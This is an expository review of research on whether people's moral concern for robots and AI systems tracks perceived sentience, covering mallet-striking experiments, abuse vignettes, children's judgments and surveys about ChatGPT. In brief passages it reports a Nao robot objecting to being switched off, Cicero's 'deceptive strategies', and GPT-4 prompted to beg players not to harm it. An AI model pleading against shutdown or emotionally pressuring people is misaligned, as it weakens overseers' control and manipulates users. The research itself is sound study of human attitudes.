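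Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, gave a similar robot eyes, thin arms and a voice. The 1,094 Japanese adults in the study watched someone make the robot from its ingredients, then watched two videos of about 90 seconds each. In one, the robot gave calm advice about a person's problems in a deep male voice. In the other, it made baby-like sounds, enjoyed a waving hand, was frightened by an expanding toy and seemed sad when the person said goodbye. Participants rated the robots on the 18 mental capacities from Gray and colleagues' survey, then imagined having to eat each one. On 7-point scales, they rated how much they would want to eat it (from 1, strongly want to, to 7, strongly do not want to) and how guilty they would feel.

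As the researchers intended, the videos led participants to rate the adviser much higher on agency and the baby-like robot much higher on experience. The median rating of guilt about eating the robot was 4 for both, with no significant difference. If guilt depended mainly on perceived experience, eating the baby-like robot should have seemed worse. The median reluctance rating was also the same for both, at 5, although a more sensitive comparison found slightly more reluctance to eat the adviser.

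Individual ratings of mind were only weakly related to the answers about eating.

| | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to eat | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| Guilt | 0.138 | 0.185 |

Shimoyama and colleagues conclude that perceived mind was not significantly related to either answer. However, they tested only whether the correlations for agency and experience differed from each other, not whether they differed from zero. In a sample of this size, even a correlation of 0.09 is unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw more mind in the robot tended to expect more guilt, but perceived experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in expected guilt.

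This is some evidence against a strong influence of perceived feeling, but it is limited. The scores for experience are relative, so the baby-like robot may have seemed to feel more than the adviser but still very little. Also, people who have just watched someone pour a robot into a mould may describe it as frightened the way they would describe a cartoon character.

The other difficulty is that the baby-like video raised perceived experience while lowering perceived agency. If each makes people feel a little guiltier, the two changes would largely cancel out, and guilt would stay about the same even though both matter. Shimoyama and colleagues could separate the two effects by adding a robot that shows both feeling and planning and a robot that shows neither, much as other researchers did with descriptions of the assistant Corion. They could also test whether being alive matters by telling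 half of the participants that the robot is made of living muscle.

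## Robots that people are asked to strike

Some robotics researchers have handed people a mallet, told them to hit a robot and timed how long they waited, rather than collecting ratings. Concern for the robot can make people wait longer, but many other things can too.

### The Hexbug and the mallet

The method of timing how long people hesitate before striking a robot comes from *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Darling and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues. In one, from 2007, people hesitated longer to switch off a robot if it had seemed intelligent, especially if it was also agreeable. In the other, people struck an intelligent robot fewer times. Both results could mean that people care about a robot's intelligence,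 or just that they assume an intelligent robot costs more. Darling and colleagues wanted to know whether empathy also makes people hesitate.

Researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists without telling them that they would have to hit anything. Each person first watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks like an insect. The toy ran around in an enclosure for about half of them and stayed still for the rest. Some participants then read a story about Frank, a friendly robot who likes red and has been excited since he played with some other bugs. Others read about an "object" that got out of the building last week and has behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The experimenter then fixed the toy to a board with a hidden magnet, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike "Frank" or "the object".

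The researchers used video to time how long each person took to strike after the instruction ended. If someone misheard the instruction, the researchers started timing after the experimenter's answer, but they counted a question such as "Will it hurt him?" as part of the delay. They recorded a refusal as a delay one second longer than the longest actual delay.

People who read no story waited 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds after the story about Frank and 6.1 seconds after the story about the object. Both differences narrowly met the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and would have missed it in a test that also allowed for stories shortening the delay. Movement made no overall difference. The stories had a clear effect only when the toy stayed still, raising the average delay from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. When it moved, the delay rose from 4.4 to 5.1 seconds,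 which could easily be due to chance.

Darling and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement had no clear effect. Some participants said they disliked cockroaches or other bugs, so seeing the toy scuttle may have made them more willing to hit it and others less willing. The stories may also have led people to expect more than such a simple toy could do.

The two stories provide a rough test of whether perceived sentience made people wait. The story about Frank describes him as friendly and excited, and the story about the object mentions no feelings, but people waited about as long after reading either one. If the stories worked by making the toy seem able to feel, the one about Frank should have had a larger effect. But the researchers did not ask participants what they thought the toy could feel, and some may have imagined feelings in an object that kept wandering off.

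After the experiment, participants completed an empathy questionnaire. Those who scored in the top half for empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, had waited an average of 6.4 seconds before striking, compared with 3.6 seconds for the bottom half. Among participants whose toy stayed still, the correlation between empathic concern and delay was 0.37 for those who had read a story and −0.12 for those who had not.

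Darling and colleagues conclude that people hesitated at least partly because they empathized with the robot. If compassionate people were just slower to hit anything, the correlation should also have appeared without a story. However, the comparison between the two correlations involves only about 50 people and was only narrowly statistically significant.

### What else slows people down

Researchers have since used versions of this task with larger and more sociable robots. They have sometimes taken a long delay before striking as a sign that a person sees the robot as sentient, although Bartneck and a colleague admitted in 2008 that they had no evidence for a similar assumption of their own. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) tested this interpretation by asking people why they hesitated.

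Researchers interviewed 65 people in Glasgow, aged 18 to 83, who had each spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall. The participants drew Pepper, watched it do tai chi and pretend to play the saxophone, and answered its questions about a shopping list. A hidden experimenter chose its replies from a script. Later, the experimenter gave each participant safety goggles and a hammer, explained that the robot would break in a way that was easy to repair, and told them to give it "one hard hit on the head". All but three agreed. Once participants stood up to hit the robot, the experimenter stopped them and asked what had been going through their minds.

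The table shows how many people mentioned each of several thoughts or feelings. Most people mentioned more than one.

| What people mentioned | Number out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the unexpected task | 30 |
| Disliking the destruction of property in general | 30 |
| Not wanting to hit the robot hard | 26 |
| Worrying about breaking something expensive | 25 |
| Thinking the damage wasteful or unnecessary | 19 |
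| Surprise at the mallet, or attention to its weight | 18 |
| Feeling a connection to Pepper | 16 |
| Worrying that Pepper might react or hit back | 13 |
| Feeling that Pepper was weaker, like a child or puppy | 9 |
| Planning how to do the most damage | 7 |

Some of these people did think about the robot's feelings. One hoped that Pepper was switched off because "he can probably feel pain and react". Thirty-three people described the robot as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. This category is broad, since people can call a robot "she" without thinking that it feels anything. Many of the other reasons people gave would apply equally to an expensive machine with no face. One participant said that smashing a toaster would also insult the engineers who had worked on it.

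A short delay is also weak evidence that someone doesn't care. Riddoch and Cross found that 37 people did not want to hit Pepper but thought they had to because it was an essential part of the experiment. Such a person might stand up at once, while someone working out how to smash the robot might take longer. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, also warn that experiments in which researchers tell people to destroy a robot may measure obedience.

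The interviews may not reveal why people hesitated. People do not always know their own reasons, and some may find it less embarrassing to mention money than pity for a machine. The interview counts also don't measure how much a reason slowed people down, only how many people mentioned it.

An experiment with Nao, a small humanoid robot, provides separate evidence that surprise matters. According to TechRadar's *Could you be emotionally blackmailed by a cute robot*, people were more likely to leave Nao switched on if it objected to being switched off. They hesitated longest when it objected after a purely practical interaction, even though they liked it less after such interactions. The researchers thought that the emotional objection conflicted with the impression people had formed. If so, some of the longest delays came from confusion rather than affection.

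Researchers can still use delay to compare two groups that face the same robot. If they randomly assign who reads a story, surprise at the task and obedience to the experimenter should affect both groups about equally, so any difference is probably due to the story. But the story might slow people by suggesting that someone in the laboratory is fond of the robot.

Comparing different kinds of things by delay is much harder. People might wait longer before hitting Pepper than before swatting a fly because Pepper costs more and the task is stranger, even if they think only the fly feels pain. To allow for this, researchers could also time how long the same people take to hit an equally expensive machine that has no face and does not talk. Riddoch and Cross similarly recommend measuring how quickly each participant responds to tasks in general.

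### Shaking a robot that cries

Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes Marieke Wieringa's research on what people will give up to avoid mistreating a robot. In one experiment, participants could do a boring task or shake a robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people were happy to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds.

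This method avoids several of the problems with timing how long people take to strike. Both options are part of the experiment, so nobody has to disobey the researcher to spare the robot. Being slow to understand the instructions would not make people choose the boring task. The robot's price cannot explain the result either, as long as the silent and crying robots were otherwise the same.

A crying robot is also unpleasant to listen to, so people might do the boring task to avoid the noise, as they would avoid setting off a car alarm. The researchers could test this with a robot that makes an equally unpleasant sound unlike crying. Wieringa reports that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulates distress, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the university gives no sample sizes or statistics, so it is unclear how large either effect was.

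### Reading about and watching abuse

Only a few experiments have asked people to harm a robot themselves. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) describes most of the evidence on robot abuse as either anecdotal or from a few laboratory studies that reveal little about ordinary life. Many researchers instead ask people to judge harm they read about or watch.

*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, with 429 and 677 participants. People read about George, a complex robot that either could or could not detect and show emotions. Its caretaker either regularly oiled its circuits or deliberately stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Participants rated how much they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the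 average ratings in the second experiment.

| | Stabbed | Oiled |
|---|---|---|
| George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| George shows no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Both the harm and the emotional abilities made George seem more capable of pain, but every average rating was well below the midpoint of 4. The first experiment had similar results.

Participants thought it much worse to stab George than to oil him, but whether he could show emotions had no statistically significant effect on how wrong they thought it was. This is some evidence against the idea that concern follows perceived sentience, because participants rated the emotional robot about a point more capable of pain. In both experiments, though, the difference in moral judgments was in the direction the researchers expected and fairly close to significance, so there may be a small effect. Participants did not think even the emotional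 robot was likely to feel pain, so the experiments tested only a narrow range of perceived sentience.

The paper's title also refers to dehumanisation. Harm raised the ratings of pain but did not detectably change the overall ratings of George's mind. People who rate pain higher usually rate the other capacities higher too, so Wieringa and colleagues infer that something else about the harm lowered those ratings. People may excuse the harm by denying the robot a mind, as meat-eaters seem to do with cows. But the analysis would give the same result if a story about stabbing affected only the answers about pain.

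Kind treatment can also make people see more feeling in a robot. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. Those who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than did those who imagined just moving it to another room. The repair group was also more reluctant to throw the robot away, but not significantly more reluctant to hit it with a bat.

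Pleasure ratings statistically accounted for the greater reluctance to throw the robot away. People may also dislike throwing away something they have worked on, regardless of what it feels. The bat result matters more for the mallet experiments because it suggests that reluctance to hit a robot may depend on other things, such as a general dislike of violence.

In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers compared how people judge violence against a robot and the same violence against a human. They used a film company's spoof video in which people kick, taunt and eventually shoot a humanoid robot. The company had filmed an actor in the robot's part and then replaced him with a computer-generated machine, so there were two nearly identical versions of fourteen abusive scenes. The 127 participants each saw one version and rated the behaviour from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required).

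The average ratings were 2.40 for abuse of the human and 2.53 for abuse of the robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the researchers excluded people who found the video unrealistic or had seen it before, the gap was slightly larger (2.41 against 2.61) but still not significant. These results don't show that people care equally about robots and humans, because each participant saw only one kind of victim and may have judged the kicks to the robot against other ways of treating robots. Participants would probably have given different answers if they had to say which victim it was worse to shoot.

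People also get angrier about the mistreatment of some robots than others. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In one, someone tore the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people laughed at, kicked and pushed a two-legged robot or a more fully humanoid one. Viewers of the two-legged and humanoid robots were about 1.1 points angrier than viewers of the spider-like robot, and their anger did not differ significantly from each other's.

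Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how human the robots looked. Viewers rated the spider as the least human, but the videos also showed different kinds of abuse. Some viewers thought that tearing off a robot's legs was a test of whether it could still walk, while laughing and kicking a robot looks like bullying. The researchers could separate these explanations by filming people laughing as they kick each of the three robots.

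Many comments were about the people in the videos rather than the robots. One viewer asked whether someone who bullies a machine would also bully a child. In both of Wieringa and colleagues' experiments, participants thought a man who stabbed a robot was generally less kind and helpful than one who oiled it. Some of the viewers' anger may therefore have come from disapproval of the abusers' character rather than concern for the robots.

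### Children and adults

Young children are more willing than adults to say that a robot can be hurt. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults about a boy who pushes someone over or calls them a mean name. The victim was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. Participants rated how much the victim was hurt and how much it could think and feel, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

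| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: can think and plan | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: can feel | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: hurt by what happened | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: can think and plan | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: can feel | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: hurt by what happened | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults thought the robot could plan and remember but could feel barely more than the toy bear. Children credited the robot with much more feeling, and thought someone who harmed it deserved about as much punishment as someone who harmed the boy.

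To find out when this changes, Reinecke and colleagues asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 about all three victims. Older children attributed less feeling to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger children did, and they thought harming the robot was more acceptable. Across the three victims, children were more likely to say that an act was not okay if they thought the victim could feel. Whether they thought the victim could think also predicted their answers, but less strongly. These results fit the hypothesis that concern follows perceived sentience.

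These findings do not show that children care less about robots because they stop believing robots feel. The researchers compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time, and older children have also learned other things about robots, such as that people own and replace them. Bartneck and Keijsers describe an earlier study in which a robot protested when an adult locked it in a closet. Slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or eventually crushing it, but fewer than one in ten thought it wrong to own and sell it.

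In another experiment, Reinecke and colleagues gave four tokens to 151 children aged 5 to 10. The children could exchange the tokens for a prize or share them with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave the robot less than younger children did. Children also tended to give more to things they believed could think or feel.

However, some children gave tokens to the rock. They may have been playing along or trying to seem generous in front of the experimenter. This makes it harder to tell whether the youngest children believe that robots have feelings or are treating them as characters in a game.

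The adults' answers about punishment are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They rated the robot 2.29 points below the boy on feeling, but reduced the punishment for harming it by only 0.37 points. For harming the toy bear, they reduced it by 0.93 points. Since adults gave the robot and the bear almost the same rating for feeling, perceived feeling can't explain why they treated the two differently. They may have been responding to the robot's greater ability to think, its price or the difficulty of repairing it. They may also have been punishing the attacker for bad behaviour, which would explain why they thought harming even a toy bear deserved some punishment.

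### Reaction and stated belief

People can feel sorry for a robot while saying that it feels nothing. One viewer in Yang and colleagues' study wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." Another thought tearing the spider apart was morally acceptable but could not explain why it hurt to watch. One person who met Pepper in Glasgow felt protective towards it despite knowing it had no emotions.

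So signs of feeling can probably make people hesitate to harm a robot even if they deny that it feels. The Radboud experiment comes closest to showing this, because the robot's cries changed what people chose to do. But Radboud University does not report what those participants believed about the robot. A direct test would vary whether a robot cries and measure what people give up to avoid harming it, with separate results for those who firmly deny that it can feel pain.

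Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may react automatically to a robot as a victim and then reason that a machine cannot suffer. People have more time for that reasoning when they fill in a questionnaire than when they hold a mallet and have a few seconds to act. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that people may treat robots coldly in experiments because they want to seem rational. This social pressure may also lead them to deny suspecting that the robot feels something, which could widen the gap between their reactions and their answers.

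The gap between belief and behavior may also be smaller than it looks. An average pain rating of 2.73 out of 7 is low, but above the minimum. A person who thinks a robot probably feels nothing might still do a few minutes of boring work in case it does. That would be reasonable and consistent with the person's belief.

If people hesitate because of a small doubt, their concern follows their stated belief. If they react automatically, their concern may still follow perceived sentience, but as a brief impression that a questionnaire misses. Researchers would then need to measure that impression separately from the hesitation. If they treated hesitation as proof that people saw the robot as sentient, no experiment could count against the hypothesis. They could instead require people to answer within a second or two whether the robot is in pain, and see whether those quick answers predict hesitation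 better than considered ones do.

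## Chatbots and other present AI systems

Most of the robots that people were asked to strike in experiments could do little more than scuttle, cry or follow a script, but they all had bodies and some had faces. ChatGPT has no body or face, but it can write working software and solve mathematical problems that most adults could not attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than the best human players. If people care about intelligence in this ordinary sense, they should be more reluctant to harm these systems than to harm an ant. If they care only about feeling, and think these systems feel nothing, they should be no more reluctant to harm them than to break a rock.

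### Ratings of 26 entities

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 American adults about fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities. The AI systems were three chatbots (ChatGPT, the companion Replika and the mental health assistant Wysa), the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, a program called AgentGPT that carries out tasks by itself, two game-playing programs, a partly self-driving Tesla, and four robots. The other entities were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a river, a corporation, a hard drive, a rock and a plate.

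Each participant saw a random half of the entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. They rated each entity's experience (pain and pleasure) and agency (planning and self-control) from 0 to 100. The moral concern score, on the same scale, averages ratings of how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

The table shows eleven of the entities. The numbers are averages, and the words show where the other entities fell. "Level" means the difference was not statistically significant.

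| Entity | Agency | Experience | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 4.0 | Level with ChatGPT | 11.7 |
| Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner | Among the lowest AI systems | 4.9 | 18.4 |
| Cicero, a game-playing program | 39.4 | Slightly above Roomba | Below ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | Below Cicero | Level with a rock | Above Cicero, below the Tesla |
| Tesla | Above ChatGPT | Level with ChatGPT | Above ChatGPT, below Jennie |
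| Sophia, a humanoid robot | Above ChatGPT | Above ChatGPT, below Jennie | Second among AI systems |
| Jennie, a robotic puppy | 21.9 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| River | Below every AI system | Slightly below Jennie | Above every AI system |
| Corporation | Above every AI system | Slightly above Jennie | Above every AI system |
| Ant | Above every AI system | Far above Jennie | Above every AI system |
| Adult human | 93.7 | 96.9 | 95.4 |

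Participants were more concerned about the ant than about any of the machines, and among the machines they were most concerned about Jennie and least about Roomba. This is what we would expect if concern follows perceived sentience. ChatGPT is a partial exception, because participants thought it could feel no more than a rock but were still somewhat more concerned about it than about the rock. The corporation is a larger exception. It scored only slightly above Jennie on feeling but received much more concern, perhaps because some participants were thinking of the people who work there.

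Agency poorly predicts how the AI systems rank on moral concern. Jennie scored lowest of the fourteen on agency and highest on concern. Cicero, which negotiates with human players in the board game Diplomacy, scored highest on agency but received less concern than ChatGPT.

Participants did not rate each system's intelligence, but they read that AlphaZero beats the best human players at its games and that Cicero competes with the best. They showed less concern for both programs than for ChatGPT, and far less than for the ant. This is evidence against the idea that concern follows intelligence, unless participants think a machine can win at chess without intelligence.

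What an AI system can do may affect how much people blame it more than how much they think it deserves protection. Participants also rated how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On this measure the Tesla averaged 54.6, about the same as a chimpanzee, although participants showed far less concern for the Tesla. Cicero scored third lowest of the AI systems even on this measure, perhaps because playing a board game gives it few chances to hurt anyone.

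A better test would ask about intelligence and feeling separately. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had participants rate ChatGPT on ten states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. Their study was about whether people trust ChatGPT's advice, but researchers could use the same questionnaire for ants and rocks and also ask how wrong it would be to harm each one.

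The ant's lead over ChatGPT may not be due to sentience, because the ant is also alive and scored higher on agency. Ladak and colleagues did not include a plant, but they cite an earlier finding by Pauketat and Anthis that people place AI and robots further from the centre of their moral circle than apple trees. Presumably few of those people thought that apple trees feel anything, so being alive or part of nature probably affected their placements. The same people also placed murderers closer to the centre than AI, which fits the sentience hypothesis, since murderers can feel pain.

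### How much perceived mind explains

In Ladak and colleagues' statistical model of the AI systems, concern rises with perceived agency as well as perceived experience, even though the system with the least agency received the most concern. Both can be true because the model mostly compares different people's ratings of the same system. For example, someone who credits ChatGPT with more planning than other people do also tends to show it more concern.

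The model can also be used to estimate how much of the difference in concern between two systems comes from perceived feeling. Jennie scored 12 points higher than Roomba on experience. The model predicts 0.43 points of concern for each point of experience, so Jennie should receive about 5 points more concern, or slightly less once agency is included. The actual gap was 17.5 points. Most of the extra concern for Jennie must therefore come from something other than perceived feeling and planning, though two questions measure perceived feeling only roughly.

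The two mind ratings explain 18% of the variation in concern for AI systems. A model of all 26 entities that also accounts for whether each is an AI system explains 48%. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI systems all seem to feel very little, so perceived feeling does little to distinguish them. Their average experience ratings span only 12 points, while the averages for all the entities run from 3.6 for a plate to 96.9 for an adult human.

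People do not seem to discount machines compared with other manufactured objects, since nearly all the AI systems received more concern than the rock, the plate and the hard drive. Machines did receive much less concern than a river. The larger model seems to show a discount, because it would predict 17.7 points less concern for an AI system than for something else if both scored zero on experience and agency. But it fits mindless things badly, predicting at least 34 points of concern for a rock, which received 11.7.

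### AI systems that receive extra concern

The four AI systems that received the most concern were Jennie, Sophia, the Tesla and Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, although participants thought the Tesla and Spot could feel no more than ChatGPT. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a physical body may explain the extra concern. Participants thought Sophia and Replika could feel about equally but showed more concern for Sophia, which has a body, unlike Replika. However, Sophia also scored higher on agency. A body is not enough by itself, since Roomba has one and received the least concern.

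A lifelike body may matter more. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) tested eleven features of imaginary AI systems and found that human-like bodies and helpful, emotionally responsive behaviour raised concern the most. Jennie looks like a puppy and was described as providing emotional support. But the descriptions of Replika and Wysa also mentioned empathy, and neither received significantly more concern than ChatGPT. Friendly behaviour may raise concern less when people only read a sentence about it.

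Syme, in a thesis at the University of York, tried to separate the effect of what a machine says from the effect of how it looks. She adapted the cyranoid method, in which a person speaks words supplied by a hidden source. Language models could pass for human when a real person delivered their words. Syme concludes that appearance and content contribute independently to the impression that a machine has a mind, and that these impressions affect people's moral decisions. If so, a chatbot in a text window lacks appearance, one of the two things that make people see a mind.

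It is also unclear what harming ChatGPT would involve. Kicking a robotic puppy is easy to picture, but a participant might take harming a chatbot to mean insulting it, deleting it or cutting the power to a data centre. Some people may have given a low rating because they could not imagine the harm. With the Tesla, some participants may have been thinking of the passengers, since damage to a car can injure them.

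Harmfulness, which lowers concern for animals, could explain Cicero's low position. Cicero was described as using "deceptive strategies", while ChatGPT was described as answering questions. But AlphaZero also received less concern than ChatGPT, and it was not described as deceptive. Perhaps participants cared less about both programs because playing board games doesn't help anyone.

### AI that makes art

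Creative ability is another possible source of extra concern, since many people think of art as an expression of feeling. DALL-E, the only one of the fourteen systems that makes pictures for people to look at, received less concern than the Tesla. Experiments by Lima and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Interacting with AI-generated paintings did not affect the moral standing of the system that made them. In the second experiment, presenting the images as worth more or less than they were also had no detectable effect on the system's moral standing.

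Participants in both experiments thought the system could create art and even experience it to a significant degree. But when the researchers overvalued the images, participants seemed to credit the system with less agency. Thinking about the system's mind also lowered their opinion of its art.

Every participant judged a system that makes art, so the experiments could not compare it with an equally capable system that does not make art. The results therefore do not show that creative ability is irrelevant to moral concern.

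### How many people think chatbots have experiences

Estimates of how many people see present AI systems as sentient range from about a tenth to more than nine tenths, largely because the questions differ. In the AIMS survey, which Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT is sentient. Respondents had first read that being sentient means having positive and negative experiences.

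Surveys that use a scale produce much higher figures. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, 67% of 300 Americans allowed that ChatGPT might have some consciousness, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people surveyed in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100. An answer of 5 on such a scale counts towards the total as much as an answer of 95.

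These results are compatible with the finding that people see ChatGPT as no more able to feel than a rock. Most people may think there is a small chance that it is conscious, but few are confident that it is. Also, the questions were about consciousness, which is broader than sentience.

The highest figure comes from *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), in which only 11 of 123 respondents thought it completely unlikely that AI could experience consciousness. Respondents might have taken this as a question about future AI, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how they see present chatbots.

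CIP, a research organisation that surveys people around the world about AI, reports that 36% of its 1,023 respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That question combines two experiences, since a person can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking that it feels anything. The respondents may also be unusually heavy users of AI. Agnew, CIP's research director, says that nearly half of them used it for emotional support every week. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, only 10% said that they used chatbots for emotional support or advice at all.

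People may also say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) makes this point about recent surveys, which treat answers as evidence of what respondents believe. It also distinguishes direct statements, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from remarks that only imply consciousness, such as "it cares". Someone who says that ChatGPT cares may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say that a car refuses to start.

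*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which chatbots seemed conscious more because they reflected on their own thinking and expressed emotion than because they appeared knowledgeable. However, the same feature could make a chatbot seem more conscious to one respondent and less conscious to another. In CIP's research, 58% found adaptive behaviour convincing, such as a change of tone or an unprompted question, compared with 37% for programmed statements of empathy. A chatbot that becomes better at mathematics may therefore not seem any more sentient.

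### Frequent users and changes in concern

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who were more familiar with language models attributed more consciousness to them. Using a chatbot might make it seem conscious, or people who already think it conscious might enjoy talking to it more. There is some evidence that exposure has an effect. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to three short prompts.

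If exposure has this effect, attributions should be rising, because many more people now use chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults used them in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them every day. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) concludes that the public is increasingly ready to see consciousness in current technology, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a "striking increase" in how often people attribute minds to AI. CIP also says that perceived consciousness is increasing, but gives no earlier figure. The difference between the American survey (67%) and the Polish one (74%) is not evidence of a trend, because the two countries may always have differed.

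It is even less clear whether concern has risen. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of 2,585 American voters surveyed that June said AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, though 21% of those aged 18 to 29 did. Evidently, many people who think ChatGPT may be slightly conscious would not give AI rights.

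They may still be concerned for it, just as most people object to cruelty to dogs without wanting dogs to be legal persons. A question about cruelty would measure concern better, and Ladak and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that asked one. Of eleven proposed rights for AI, protection against cruelty was the only one that people supported, and most supported it only weakly. Repeating that question today, alongside one about whether chatbots feel anything, would show whether concern and perceived feeling have risen together.

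In an exploratory analysis, Ladak and colleagues found that each extra point of familiarity with AI was associated with 1.8 more points of concern, even among people who attributed the same agency and experience to the systems. That amounts to a difference of roughly ten points between the least and most familiar participants. The analysis cannot show that familiarity causes concern. If it does, people could become more reluctant to harm chatbots simply by getting used to them, without coming to believe that chatbots feel more.

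## AI systems described as able to feel

People think nearly all present AI systems feel very little, but descriptions of imaginary machines can vary much more in how much feeling they mention. If readers are randomly assigned different descriptions and their moral concern differs as a result, the descriptions caused the difference, though perhaps for some reason other than the feelings mentioned.

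### Eleven features compared

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,163 Americans compared imaginary "artificial beings". The beings varied in eleven features, seven that earlier studies had often examined and four that people in a preliminary study considered important. Most features had three levels, "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". Each participant saw thirteen pairs of beings, described by seven of the eleven features at randomly chosen levels, and said which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

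A single choice is almost no evidence of any one feature's effect, because the two beings usually differ in several features. One might cooperate with people but have no body, while the other looks human but ignores right and wrong. These differences balance out over the experiment's 30,238 descriptions because the features vary independently. The researchers estimated the effect of expressing emotions by comparing how often participants chose beings that express emotions to a great extent with how often they chose beings that do not express emotions at all.

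Very expressive beings were chosen 22.1 percentage points more often than beings that express no emotion. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so the average being was chosen half the time. This implies that very expressive beings were chosen in about 61% of their comparisons and those that express no emotion in about 39%.

The table shows the effects of the nine features that describe a being's abilities or behaviour, in percentage points.

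| Feature | From "not at all" to "a great extent" | From "somewhat" to "a great extent" |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Has a complex program | 9.1 | 3.6 |
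| Uses intelligence | Not tested | 8.4 |

The other two features were the being's body and its purpose. A human-like body raised the chance of being chosen by 15.9 points compared with no body, and a robot-like body raised it by 6.6. Participants also favoured beings made for companionship over those made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments, by 8 to 12 points.

The first column understates the effect of intelligence here. Every being the researchers described had some intelligence, because a being without any could hardly recognise emotions or act on moral judgments. They therefore left intelligence out of their ranking of the effects. The second column compares the same step for every feature, and intelligence has the third-largest effect there.

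Participants had to choose one being from each pair, even if they thought it was fine to smash any machine. A feature can therefore strongly affect which being people choose even if they think harming either one is barely wrong.

### Expressed emotion and felt emotion

The researchers deliberately described behaviour and left the capacity to feel out of the eleven features, because some people believe that machines cannot feel and would have found a feeling machine hard to judge. A participant might protect a being that expresses emotions because it seems to feel them, but also because it resembles a person or sounds like pleasant company.

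Displays of emotion do not always convince people that a machine feels. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an experiment in which Caviola and a colleague instructed the language model GPT-4 to act as if it were sentient. Participants could earn more money in a game by "harming" the model. It vividly described its suffering and begged them to stop if they did, and expressed gratitude or relief if they spared it. Participants rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards, and tended to regard its emotions as pretence. Participants in the conjoint experiment were judging imaginary beings, so they had less reason to suspect pretence, but they also may not have assumed that expressed emotions were real.

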